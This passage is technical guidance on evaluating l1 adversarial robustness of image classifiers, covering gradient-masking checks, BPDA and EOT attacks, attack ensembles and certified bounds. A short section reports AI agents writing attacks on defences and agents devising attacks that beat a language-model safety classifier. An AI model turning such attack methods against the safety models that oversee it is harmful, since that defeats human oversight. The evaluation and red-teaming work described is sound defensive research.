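An l1 score is hard to interpret unless ε is measured on pixel values between 0 and 1. On the 0-to-255 scale, the usual budget of ε = 12 becomes 3,060. Many networks also rescale their inputs, usually dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If an attack applies a budget of 12 to the rescaled values, it can change the original image by only about 3 in total, and the defence looks much stronger than it is.

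The evaluator should use the exact projection and record the total change in each final image. If that change is far below ε in failed attacks, the projection may be wasting budget. Zero gradients also have this effect, because they leave the image where it started.

An attack with a fixed update fraction k should be run with several values of k, for example from 0.001 to 0.1, and an image should count as broken if any run succeeds. The best value varied between networks in Croce and Hein's tests, and a poorly chosen value could hide most of a network's weakness.

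At least one strong attack should differ from the one used in training. Carlini and colleagues advise this even when the training attack is the strongest known, because training has tuned the defence against it. The network that resisted SLIDE but fell to nearly 0% accuracy under l1-APGD is an example of this risk under l1. A defence trained with l1-APGD should also be tested with B&B or SLIDE, because l1-AutoAttack relies mostly on l1-APGD. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues suggested starting with EAD for l1, but l1-APGD later beat it on all twelve of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks.

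The attacker should also know everything about the defence except any random values the defence draws afresh for each input. A defence can't rely on a fixed secret if an attacker can work it out from the network's outputs.

### Checks that show whether an attack worked

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from faults they had seen in published evaluations. They warn that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the strongest defences do not. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned part of this advice into six automatic indicators. They tested the indicators on seven published defences, using l∞ budgets and 100 images per defence.

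The fastest check is to compute the gradient on a few images before running any attack. Pintor and colleagues flag a defence if the gradient is zero, or the computation fails, on even one of ten images. This catches rounding steps and very large logits. For l1, it also helps to count the gradient's non-zero entries, because an attack that changes 31 coordinates per step needs at least 31 of them.

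A non-zero gradient can still be useless. Another indicator therefore samples 100 points within an l2 distance of 0.001 and measures how much the loss L varies:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \Big|\frac{L(x) - L(x+\delta_i)}{L(x)}\Big|\Big\}$$

A value of 0.1 or more triggers a warning. The k-winners-take-all defence triggered it on all ten images. But the check uses such a small radius that it cannot detect changes in the loss farther away. The MNIST networks that ignored pixel values below 0.3 could pass both checks.

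During the attack, the loss should rise and then level off. With $B_t$ as the highest loss up to iteration t of n, the share of the total gain that came in the last ten iterations is

$$D = \frac{B_n - B_{n-10}}{B_n - B_0}$$

Pintor and colleagues consider an attack unfinished if D is at least 1%. If the loss rose by 2.0 in total and by 0.1 in the last ten iterations, D is 5%, and the attack needs more iterations or a better step size. Multi-radius l1-APGD needs this check within its final phase because the earlier phases use larger budgets. A flat loss curve doesn't prove that the attack has converged, since an attack with zero gradients also produces one.

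An attack can succeed without anyone noticing. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point it reached, even if an earlier point had fooled the network. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, this flaw hid successful attacks on 23% of images. Storing the best point, as l1-APGD does, fixes the problem.

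More iterations or restarts should not keep lowering the score. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves. l1-APGD needs a fresh run for this, because its schedule depends on the planned length. Tramèr and colleagues showed how much an unfinished attack can miss when they tested an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with one another. At an l∞ budget of 0.01, its designers had reported 48% accuracy under attacks with only ten iterations:

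| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| B&B added | 5% |
| B&B repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 iterations made no difference, so it had converged at 10%, yet adversarial examples existed for every image. When one attack stops improving, a different attack may still do better.

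Accuracy must also fall to zero as ε grows, because a large enough budget lets an attacker turn any image into one from another class. Carlini and colleagues note that at an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can make every image solid grey, so no classifier can beat random guessing. An l1 budget of 1,536 is enough to do the same to any CIFAR-10 image, since no coordinate is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. An ordinary classifier's accuracy should reach zero long before that.

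One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied used error-correcting codes to combine several networks, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.5. Guessing among ten classes gives only 10%, so the reported accuracy proved that the attack was failing, although the designers took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. The attack failed because of a numerically unstable chain of logarithms. Removing the logarithms and using a better loss lowered accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Tramèr and colleagues then targeted each wrong class in turn, ran each of these attacks five times and kept any successful adversarial example found during a run, which lowered accuracy to under 5%.

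Reaching zero robust accuracy at a huge budget is little evidence that the attack works at ε = 12. l1-APGD's first step grows with the budget, so a run at a very large ε resembles a random search and may succeed even if the gradients are useless close to the image. Failing to reach zero is not conclusive either. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on six recent defences, and for each defence the attack failed on two to ten of ten images. They call those evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the attack can get stuck, but not that it missed adversarial examples within the much smaller budget of 8/255.

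Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks, either in total or on many individual images. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, flags an entry if the Square Attack gives the lowest score. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because gradient-free attacks often need far more queries than the 5,000 in l1-AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 is not unusual. Randomised defences also make these attacks less reliable, since the model's output for the same image can change from one query to the next.

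Adversarial examples made on another network should not fool the defended network more often than a direct attack does. To check this, Carlini and colleagues recommend using a source network as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence, and adversarial examples that fool the source network with high confidence. If the transferred examples succeed on many images where direct attacks failed, the defence is probably masking its gradients. If they fail, the source network may have been too different from the defended one.

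Some designers unintentionally rely on transfer. The original test of a defence based on JPEG compression attacked the network without the compression, then tried the resulting images on the full defence. When Pintor and colleagues repeated that test, 78% of the images fooled the network without compression but not the full defence. The defence appeared to have 74% accuracy, but this fell to 1% once the attack took the compression into account.

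The table shows all seven defences under their designers' attacks, under APGD with two losses, and after Pintor and colleagues had fixed the faults that their indicators found:

| Defence | Designers' attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
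| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on noise and attack steps | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

APGD's adaptive step size was enough to break the ensemble that had withstood ten steps of PGD. On other defences, the result depended on the choice of loss, and neither loss was always better. Three defences kept at least 12% accuracy under both versions of APGD but far less under the fixed attack. Each defence was tested on only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but most of the gaps are much larger.

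Two indicators stayed active for k-winners-take-all after the fixes, suggesting that the 9% score was still too high. Tramèr and colleagues had used ten times as many random samples per step and reached 0.16% or less. If no indicator is active, the attack is free of six known faults, but Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack could still lower the score.

### Attacks designed for the defence

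To design an attack on a specific defence, the evaluator reads its code, finds the part that stops ordinary attacks, and changes the gradient or the loss to get around it. Tramèr and colleagues advise staying as close as possible to plain gradient steps, because a simple attack is easier to debug when it fails.

If part of a defence has no useful derivative, the attack can use a differentiable stand-in. Suppose the defence processes an image with a function h, such as rounding, and passes the result to a network f. The attack computes f(h(x)) exactly, but uses the derivative of a smooth function that behaves like h when it computes the gradient. If h changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in returns its input unchanged:

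$$\nabla_x L\big(f(h(x)), y\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = h(x)}$$

For example, if h rounds 0.43 to 0.5, its derivative is zero, so an exact gradient would give the attack no direction. The stand-in uses the network's gradient at 0.5 as if rounding had not happened. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It affects only the search, so the evaluator still tests each result on the real defence.

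A poor stand-in gives the attack poor step directions. l1 attacks may be especially sensitive to this because a sparse l1 step depends on which gradient entries are largest as well as on their signs, while an l∞ step uses only the signs.

If a defence is random, a single gradient describes only one random draw r. The attack should average n gradients before each step, a method known as Expectation over Transformation, or EOT:

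$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_j}(x), y\big)$$

Averaging $n$ independent draws reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about six for 40 draws. Averaging probably matters more under l1, because an attack that picks the 31 largest entries of a noisy gradient tends to pick coordinates where the noise is large.

Tramèr and colleagues combined both techniques against ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and then reconstructs the image. At an l∞ budget of 8/255, using a stand-in gradient alone reduced accuracy to 35% for a normally trained version and 50% for an adversarially trained one. Also averaging gradients over 40 random masks reduced accuracy to 15% and 32%. The same kind of network keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

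The attack has to average over the defence's randomness as it computes each gradient. Mixup Inference, which proposes blending each input with random other images, reports about 57% accuracy against an attack that instead averages several finished adversarial examples. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient computation, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

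Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a random defence with its random draw fixed. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it. The attack's final images then need testing on fresh draws, because a random defence can make mistakes by chance. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested got 5% to 10% of its answers wrong when they submitted the same unaltered image repeatedly.

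Attacking a defence that rejects suspicious images usually requires a new loss. One of the thirteen defences had a classifier and a separate detector for each class, and accepted an image only if the predicted class's detector scored it highly enough. Its designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, which wasted budget on detectors that did not affect the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class, pushed the classifier towards it, raised only that class's detector score, and repeated this for every other wrong class. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Before relying on a new attack, an evaluator should confirm that it works on a defence already known to be weak.

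### An invented example

This defence and all its numbers are invented. A CIFAR-10 classifier rounds each pixel value to the nearest eighth, adds fresh random noise and then classifies the result. It gets 84% of unaltered images right. Its designers trained it with ten-step SLIDE. They also used SLIDE to evaluate it on 1,000 images, and report 58% robust accuracy at ε = 12. They generated the adversarial examples on the classifier without the rounding and noise, then tested them on the full defence.

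The evaluator counts an image as broken if the defence misclassifies the same altered version in more than half of 100 fresh draws. Each row pools all the attacks so far:

| Check | Finding | Change to the attack | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' test | – | – | 58.0% |
| Units | The budget applies to pixels in [0,1] | None | 58.0% |
| Gradients | Rounding makes them all zero | Stand-in for rounding | 50.0% |
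| Randomness | Two gradients at one point share 11 of their top 31 coordinates | Average over 40 draws | 44.0% |
| Projection | Failed attacks use 8.3 of the budget on average | Exact projection | 42.5% |
| Update fraction | k = 0.03 beats the default of 0.01 | Five values of k | 39.0% |
| Training attack | Every attack so far is a form of SLIDE | l1-APGD with two losses | 31.0% |
| Convergence | Gains stop at 400 iterations | 400 iterations, ten restarts | 28.5% |
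| Gradient-free | The Square Attack alone leaves 49%, but breaks seven new images | Add its results | 27.8% |
| Transfer | Examples from an undefended copy break two new images | Add their results | 27.6% |
| Larger budgets | Accuracy is 9% at ε = 24 and 0% at ε = 60 | None | 27.6% |

The stand-in and the averaging together remove 14 points, because the designers had never attacked the complete defence. l1-APGD removes another eight by finding adversarial examples that the network had not been trained with SLIDE to resist. The drop in each row depends on the order of the checks, so if the evaluator had run l1-APGD earlier, trying more values of k might have changed almost nothing.

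The seven images that only the Square Attack broke deserve a closer look, but they are too few to suggest serious masking. With 100 such images, the evaluator would have rechecked the stand-in and the averaging before trusting the score.

The evaluator then trains the same network without the rounding and noise, and attacks it just as thoroughly. Its robust accuracy is 27.0%. The difference of 0.6 points is well within sampling error, so the rounding and noise add no measurable robustness. The evaluator can justifiably claim that the defended network's robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is at most 27.6% at ε = 12, with a sampling uncertainty of about ±2.8 points for CIFAR-10 images in general.

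### What to report

Other researchers can check such a claim only if they can repeat the attack. For an l1 defence, they need:

- the threat model, with ε on the [0,1] scale and any assumptions about what the attacker knows;
- accuracy on unaltered images and the number of test images;
- each attack's loss, iterations, restarts, projection and values of k;
- the attack used in training;
- any stand-ins, the number of draws per gradient, and the rule for scoring random outputs;
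- the score with all attacks pooled image by image;
- the code and the exact trained network.

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates. They also say that comparisons should use the latest score for each older defence, so one originally reported at 99% but reduced to 80% by a later attack should be compared at 80%. For defences that reject images, the report should show how many unaltered images they reject at each threshold. Releasing code matters because rebuilding a defence can take longer than attacking it. For their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long reimplementing defences as evaluating them.

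Reporting has improved a good deal, as a recent l∞ defence shows. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) describe a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. They report 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, averaging 20 gradients per step. They also vary the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, use five restarts, and run the Square Attack and a transfer attack. They test a version with fixed starting states, which helps to separate robustness from the effect of randomness. Some of these checks could be stronger, since PGD averages only five gradients per step and the transferred examples come from a ResNet-50, a very different kind of network.

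### AI agents that attack defences

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, because each attack needs its own design. AI agents now do some of that design work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from research code and 24 from a course that presents defences as clean, simple exercises. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that reduces accuracy to less than half its normal level.

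In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the research defences. In the final version, a group of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. The best single model named there, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%. These results are for 2025 models, so they probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

The agents worked through the same steps as a human evaluator, which showed where they got stuck. Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and built a working single-step attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore in old or messy code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the machine learning library TensorFlow. Misleading gradients were a separate obstacle: in one case, the agent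 replaced a component that had no derivative with an invented gradient that was meaningless but non-zero, so it would have passed the simplest gradient check.

The benchmark uses l∞ budgets, and its threshold is too loose for a final robustness score. A defence whose accuracy falls from 80% to 39% counts as broken, although its true accuracy under attack might be close to zero. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also warn that some of their versions of the defences may be weaker than the originals.

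Results for language models suggest that agents can invent attacks as well as adapt them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that automated attacks on language models were slow and often did worse than human experts, whereas simple algorithms had long outperformed people at breaking image defences. In *Claudini* (2026), agents given more than 30 existing attack methods designed better ones. The best succeeded up to 80% of the time against one safety model, compared with less than 50% for the existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing defences.

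Agents suit l1 testing because a short program can verify any successful attack they find, even if nobody understands how they found it. When an agent fails, the evaluator still has to run the same checks as for any other failed attack.

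## How far a measured score may be from the worst case

The hypothetical classifier in the last section scored 27.6%, but that is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, which could be closer to 27% or to 15%. An evaluator can tighten this bound by comparing the attack with the best results of many others, or set a lower bound by proving that some images have no adversarial example within the budget.

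### From one score to a curve

A run of l1-APGD at ε = 12 shows only whether it found an adversarial example within that budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that alters the decision:

$$d^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d \text{ and a decision other than } y$$

FAB, EAD, ALMA and B&B all search for the smallest change to an image $x$ that makes the network misclassify it. None of them is certain to find the minimum, so the distance $d_a(x)$ that an attack $a$ finds is an upper bound on the true minimum $d^*(x)$. An image that the network misclassifies without any change has a distance of 0.

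The distances for n test images give the robust accuracy at every budget at once:

$$\rho_a(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d_a(x_i) > \epsilon\big]$$

The curve of a network's accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget ε starts at the accuracy on unaltered images and falls as ε grows. Two networks' curves can cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten l2 budgets, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

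A curve still averages over the test images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, test especially weak inputs instead. They give a few training images a wrong label, train the network, and then measure how often an attack makes it predict the original label. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an l∞ budget of 8/255, attacks succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images and 91.10% of the mislabelled ones. But the mislabelled images lay close to a decision boundary by design, and the attack pushed them back towards their correct class, so the 91.10% figure does not estimate the risk for ordinary inputs.

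### The attack frontier

A curve from one attack has the same weakness as a single score, since the attack may have missed smaller changes. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, therefore compare each attack with a whole pool. For every image, they take the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found:

$$d_{\text{front}}(x) = \min_{a \in \text{pool}} d_a(x)$$

The curve of these distances is the empirical attack frontier. It applies AutoAttack's per-image rule to distances instead of successes and failures.

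Their score measures how close one attack's curve comes to the frontier. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero robust accuracy, and let $A_a$ be the area under an attack's curve from 0 to $\epsilon_0$. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), is

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{front}}}$$

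An attack that finds nothing up to $\epsilon_0$ scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, or 100%.

Each image contributes its distance to the area, up to a limit of $\epsilon_0$, so the area is the average of these capped distances. Suppose a network classifies three images correctly and two attacks find these distances:

| | Attack P | Attack Q | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
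| Image 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Image 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Image 3 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Area up to $\epsilon_0 = 12$ | 8.67 | 9.00 | 7.67 |
| AOI | 77% | 69% | 100% |

For attack P, the index is (12 − 8.67)/(12 − 7.67), or 77%. At ε = 12, Q matches the frontier with 0% robust accuracy, while P leaves 33%. At ε = 5, P matches the frontier with 67% and Q leaves 100%. P has the higher index because it is closer to the frontier on average, but Q is the better choice for an evaluator who cares only about ε = 12.

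The index also depends heavily on the most robust image, which sets $\epsilon_0$. If both attacks needed a change of 60 for image 3, their scores would rise to 97% and 96%, even though their results on the other two images would be the same. An index close to 100% can therefore hide large differences at small budgets.

A perfect index would not prove that an attack had found the worst case, because the frontier is only an upper bound. If every attack in the pool misses an adversarial example, the frontier will not reflect it.

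### How close single attacks come

AttackBench tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Each attack may use up to 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network. Fixed-budget attacks such as l1-APGD search for the smallest perturbation budget ε at which they succeed.

PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the balance between changing the decision and keeping the perturbation small, was the best l1 attack on CIFAR-10. It averaged 93.2%, compared with 90.9% for l1-APGD and 70% for EAD. On ImageNet, l1-APGD led with 98% to PDPGD's 97.3%, but took about three times as long. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so each one missed smaller perturbations that others found.

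The top-ranked attacks all changed their step size during the run. This gives some support for using adaptive steps, although the attacks also differed in many other ways.

Implementation mattered more than the choice between the leading algorithms. The ART library's version of l1-APGD scored only about 26% on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts at each budget, which is five in ART and one in the original code. The extra starts used up the queries before the search could reach smaller budgets.

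### Turning APGD into a minimum-norm attack

Searching over ε is wasteful because every new budget requires another run. Scionis and colleagues built APGD_min, which adjusts the budget for each image within a single run:

1. Estimate the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient, and use it as the first radius.
2. Take an APGD step and project the result onto the region allowed by the current radius.
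3. If the new point is adversarial, shrink the radius towards the size of the smallest successful change so far. Otherwise, expand it.
4. Scale the step size in proportion to the radius, and make smaller radius adjustments as the run goes on.

At its checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example. The l1 version keeps l1-APGD's sparse steps, exact projection and sparsity check.

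For l1, the first radius is the gap to the boundary divided by the largest absolute gradient entry. This formula ignores the pixel box. In the earlier FAB example, it gives 0.34 instead of 0.5, so the attack would start too close to the image and have to expand its radius.

### Dividing a fixed number of queries

Since no single attack reaches the frontier, Scionis and colleagues asked which combination comes closest for a given number of queries. Their l1 pool contains APGD_min with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, PDPGD, ALMA, and FMN, an earlier attack whose adaptive radius APGD_min adopts. It also includes random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. Each run has at most 1,000 queries, or 500 steps.

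The study covers 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network. Scionis and colleagues used 17 networks to choose the ensemble and held out the other 13 to test it.

A greedy algorithm divides the queries among the attacks. It starts with none assigned and considers every increase to each attack's share, in multiples of 100, that fits the remaining budget. It makes the increase that raises the average AOI most per added query, and repeats this until the budget runs out or no increase helps. For example, it chooses a gain of 0.4 points for 200 queries over a gain of 1 point for 1,000. This method doesn't guarantee the best division, but trying every division would take far too long.

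The 12,000-query l1 ensemble uses 9,000 queries for APGD_min, 2,700 for PDPGD and 300 for FMN. It leaves out ALMA and all targeted runs. Most of the queries go to random restarts, which fits the earlier finding that a single run of l1-APGD misses adversarial examples. The ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries are nested, so an evaluator can begin with the smallest and extend it later.

### Comparing the ensemble with AutoAttack

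AutoAttack gives a score at one budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows the l1 results for the 13 held-out networks. The reference budgets are ε = 12 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 40 for ImageNet.

| | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AOI | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
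| Networks where the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on the whole curve | – | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Mean robust accuracy at the reference ε | 14.0% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Networks where the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack at the reference ε | – | 2 | 7 | 10 |

At 12,000 queries, the ensemble's advantage at the reference budget averages 0.6 points and ranges from a 0.3-point loss to a 2.5-point gain.

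At the reference budget, AutoAttack used fewer queries than the 4,000-query ensemble on every held-out network, because it skips images it has already broken. It used between 219 and 3,682 queries per image, depending on the network. Despite using more queries, the ensemble left robust accuracy 0.9 points higher on average. AutoAttack therefore makes better use of a small number of queries when the score is for one known ε. The ensemble's queries give the whole curve, which AutoAttack can trace only by running again at each budget.

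The curve comparison is also slightly uncertain, because straight lines between ten points can lie above or below AutoAttack's real curve, and the mean difference in AOI is only about one point.

Twelve of the held-out networks had l∞ training and one had l0 training, so none was an l1 defence. The closest evidence for l1 defences comes from two of the networks used to choose the ensemble. On the l1-trained network from Jiang and colleagues, who proposed Fast-EG-l1, AutoAttack left 52.0% robust accuracy and the 12,000-query ensemble left 51.7%. On the multi-norm network from Maini and colleagues, the figures were 41.3% and 40.3%. More than doubling the queries broke only three more images per 1,000 on the first network and ten more on the second, but both methods rely heavily on versions of l1-APGD and could miss the same adversarial examples it does.

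Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient attacks, so it does not accurately measure the robustness of defences that mask their gradients. On the k-winners-take-all network, for example, a frontier built without the Square Attack could be far too high, and the ensemble could still have an AOI close to 100%. Evaluators can add gradient-free attacks to the pool, because building the frontier requires only a distance for each image.

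The same caution applies when using curves to choose between defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence after 4,000 queries if its curve already lies below the 12,000-query curve of an established one. This saves computation, and since more queries can only lower the new defence's curve, it cannot rise to the established defence's current score. But that score is also an upper bound, which a stronger attack might lower, so the rule does not prove which defence is more robust.

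### Proving robustness from below

A certificate proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the decision on a particular image. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so on the same classifier, images and budget, the true value must lie between the two measurements:

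$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Randomized smoothing can certify large networks because it treats them as black boxes. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with a base network, and chooses the class with the most votes. For l1, the usual method adds independent noise between −λ and λ to every coordinate. Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that changing an image by a total of $\|\delta\|_1$ changes the probability of any class by at most $\|\delta\|_1 / (2\lambda)$.

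Let $p_A$ be the probability of the leading class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. In the worst case, a change lowers the first and raises the second at the maximum rate, so the gap closes at a rate of 1/λ. The decision is therefore safe for every change smaller than

$$r = \lambda\,(p_A - p_B)$$

With λ = 6, $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is 4.2. In practice, the standard procedure estimates the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

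### Certificates without sampling error

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaces the added noise with random thresholds. When λ is at least 0.5, the method draws a threshold $s_i$ between 0 and 2λ for each coordinate. A threshold below 1 splits the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals, and the method replaces the coordinate's value with the midpoint of its interval. For example, a threshold of 0.4 changes a value of 0.66 to 0.7. If the threshold is 1 or more, the value becomes 0.5, which carries no information about the original value.

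The proof is short. A change to coordinate i affects the processed image only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which has probability $|\delta_i| / (2\lambda)$. The probability that any coordinate changes after processing is at most the sum of these:

$$P(\text{processed images differ}) \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}$$

If the processed images are identical, the base network gives the same output for both. The class probabilities can therefore differ by at most this bound, which gives the same certified radius as before.

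The sum is a valid bound even if the thresholds depend on one another, so Levine and Feizi derive every threshold from one random number plus a fixed offset for each coordinate. Stored pixels have only 256 possible values, so the random number needs only 2λ × 255 settings. The method can try them all, which makes the certificates exact, with no sampling error. At the largest noise level they tested, λ is about 6.06, and the method needs roughly 3,100 passes through the network instead of 100,000. Certification took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise.

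The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the better of two training methods in each case:

| Radius | Uniform noise | Deterministic method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.09% | 72.25% |
| 1 | 60.36% | 63.07% |
| 2 | 47.08% | 51.33% |
| 3 | 38.55% | 42.67% |
| 4 | 27.12% | 36.46% |

Each column combines results from more than one classifier, because Levine and Feizi chose the best noise level separately for each radius. More noise allows larger certificates but removes information from the image. The deterministic classifier with the best result at radius 0.5 had 81.50% accuracy on unaltered images, and the one with the best result at radius 4 had 54.96%.

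Even a perfect vote could not certify the usual budget of 12 with these settings. The gap $p_A - p_B$ is at most 1, so the certified radius cannot exceed λ, which is about 6.06 at the largest noise level.

These formulas also ignore the pixel box, which matters as much for certificates as for attacks. They account for changes that would push pixels below 0 or above 1, which no valid attack can use. In *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voracek and Hein (2023) derived formulas that exclude such changes, which significantly improved l1 certificates without altering the classifier or the noise.

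Some figures published as certified accuracy are estimates rather than proven lower bounds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% at an l1 radius of 3 on CIFAR-10, almost twice the figure in the table. The method runs the network once and approximates its response to noise with a linear model. Its l1 figures are estimates because the confidence interval accounts for sampling from this approximation but not for the approximation's own error, and because the theory assumes Gaussian noise and l2 changes.

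### Reading the gap between the two bounds

Certified accuracies are usually much lower than accuracies under attack. At a budget of 4, Shirian and colleagues' strongest attack on a multi-norm network from Maini and colleagues succeeded on only 12.8% of images, while the best certified accuracy in the table at that radius is 36.46%. These figures come from different classifiers, so they are not upper and lower bounds on the robustness of either one. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and without attacking that classifier, an evaluator cannot tell how far its true robustness exceeds 36.46%.

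The same problem arises if an evaluator certifies a smoothed classifier but attacks its base network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that smoothing builds a new classifier around the base network. The certificate applies only to that new classifier, so the attack must include the smoothing noise and the vote.

When both bounds apply to the same classifier, a gap can come from a weak attack, a loose certificate or both. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compared certified accuracy with accuracy under projected gradient attacks for a CIFAR-10 network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change with the input. The standard certificate, here based on Gaussian noise rather than designed for l1, ignores that limit. Accounting for the limit raised certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack, so part of the original gap came from the certificate rather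 than from adversarial examples the attack had missed.
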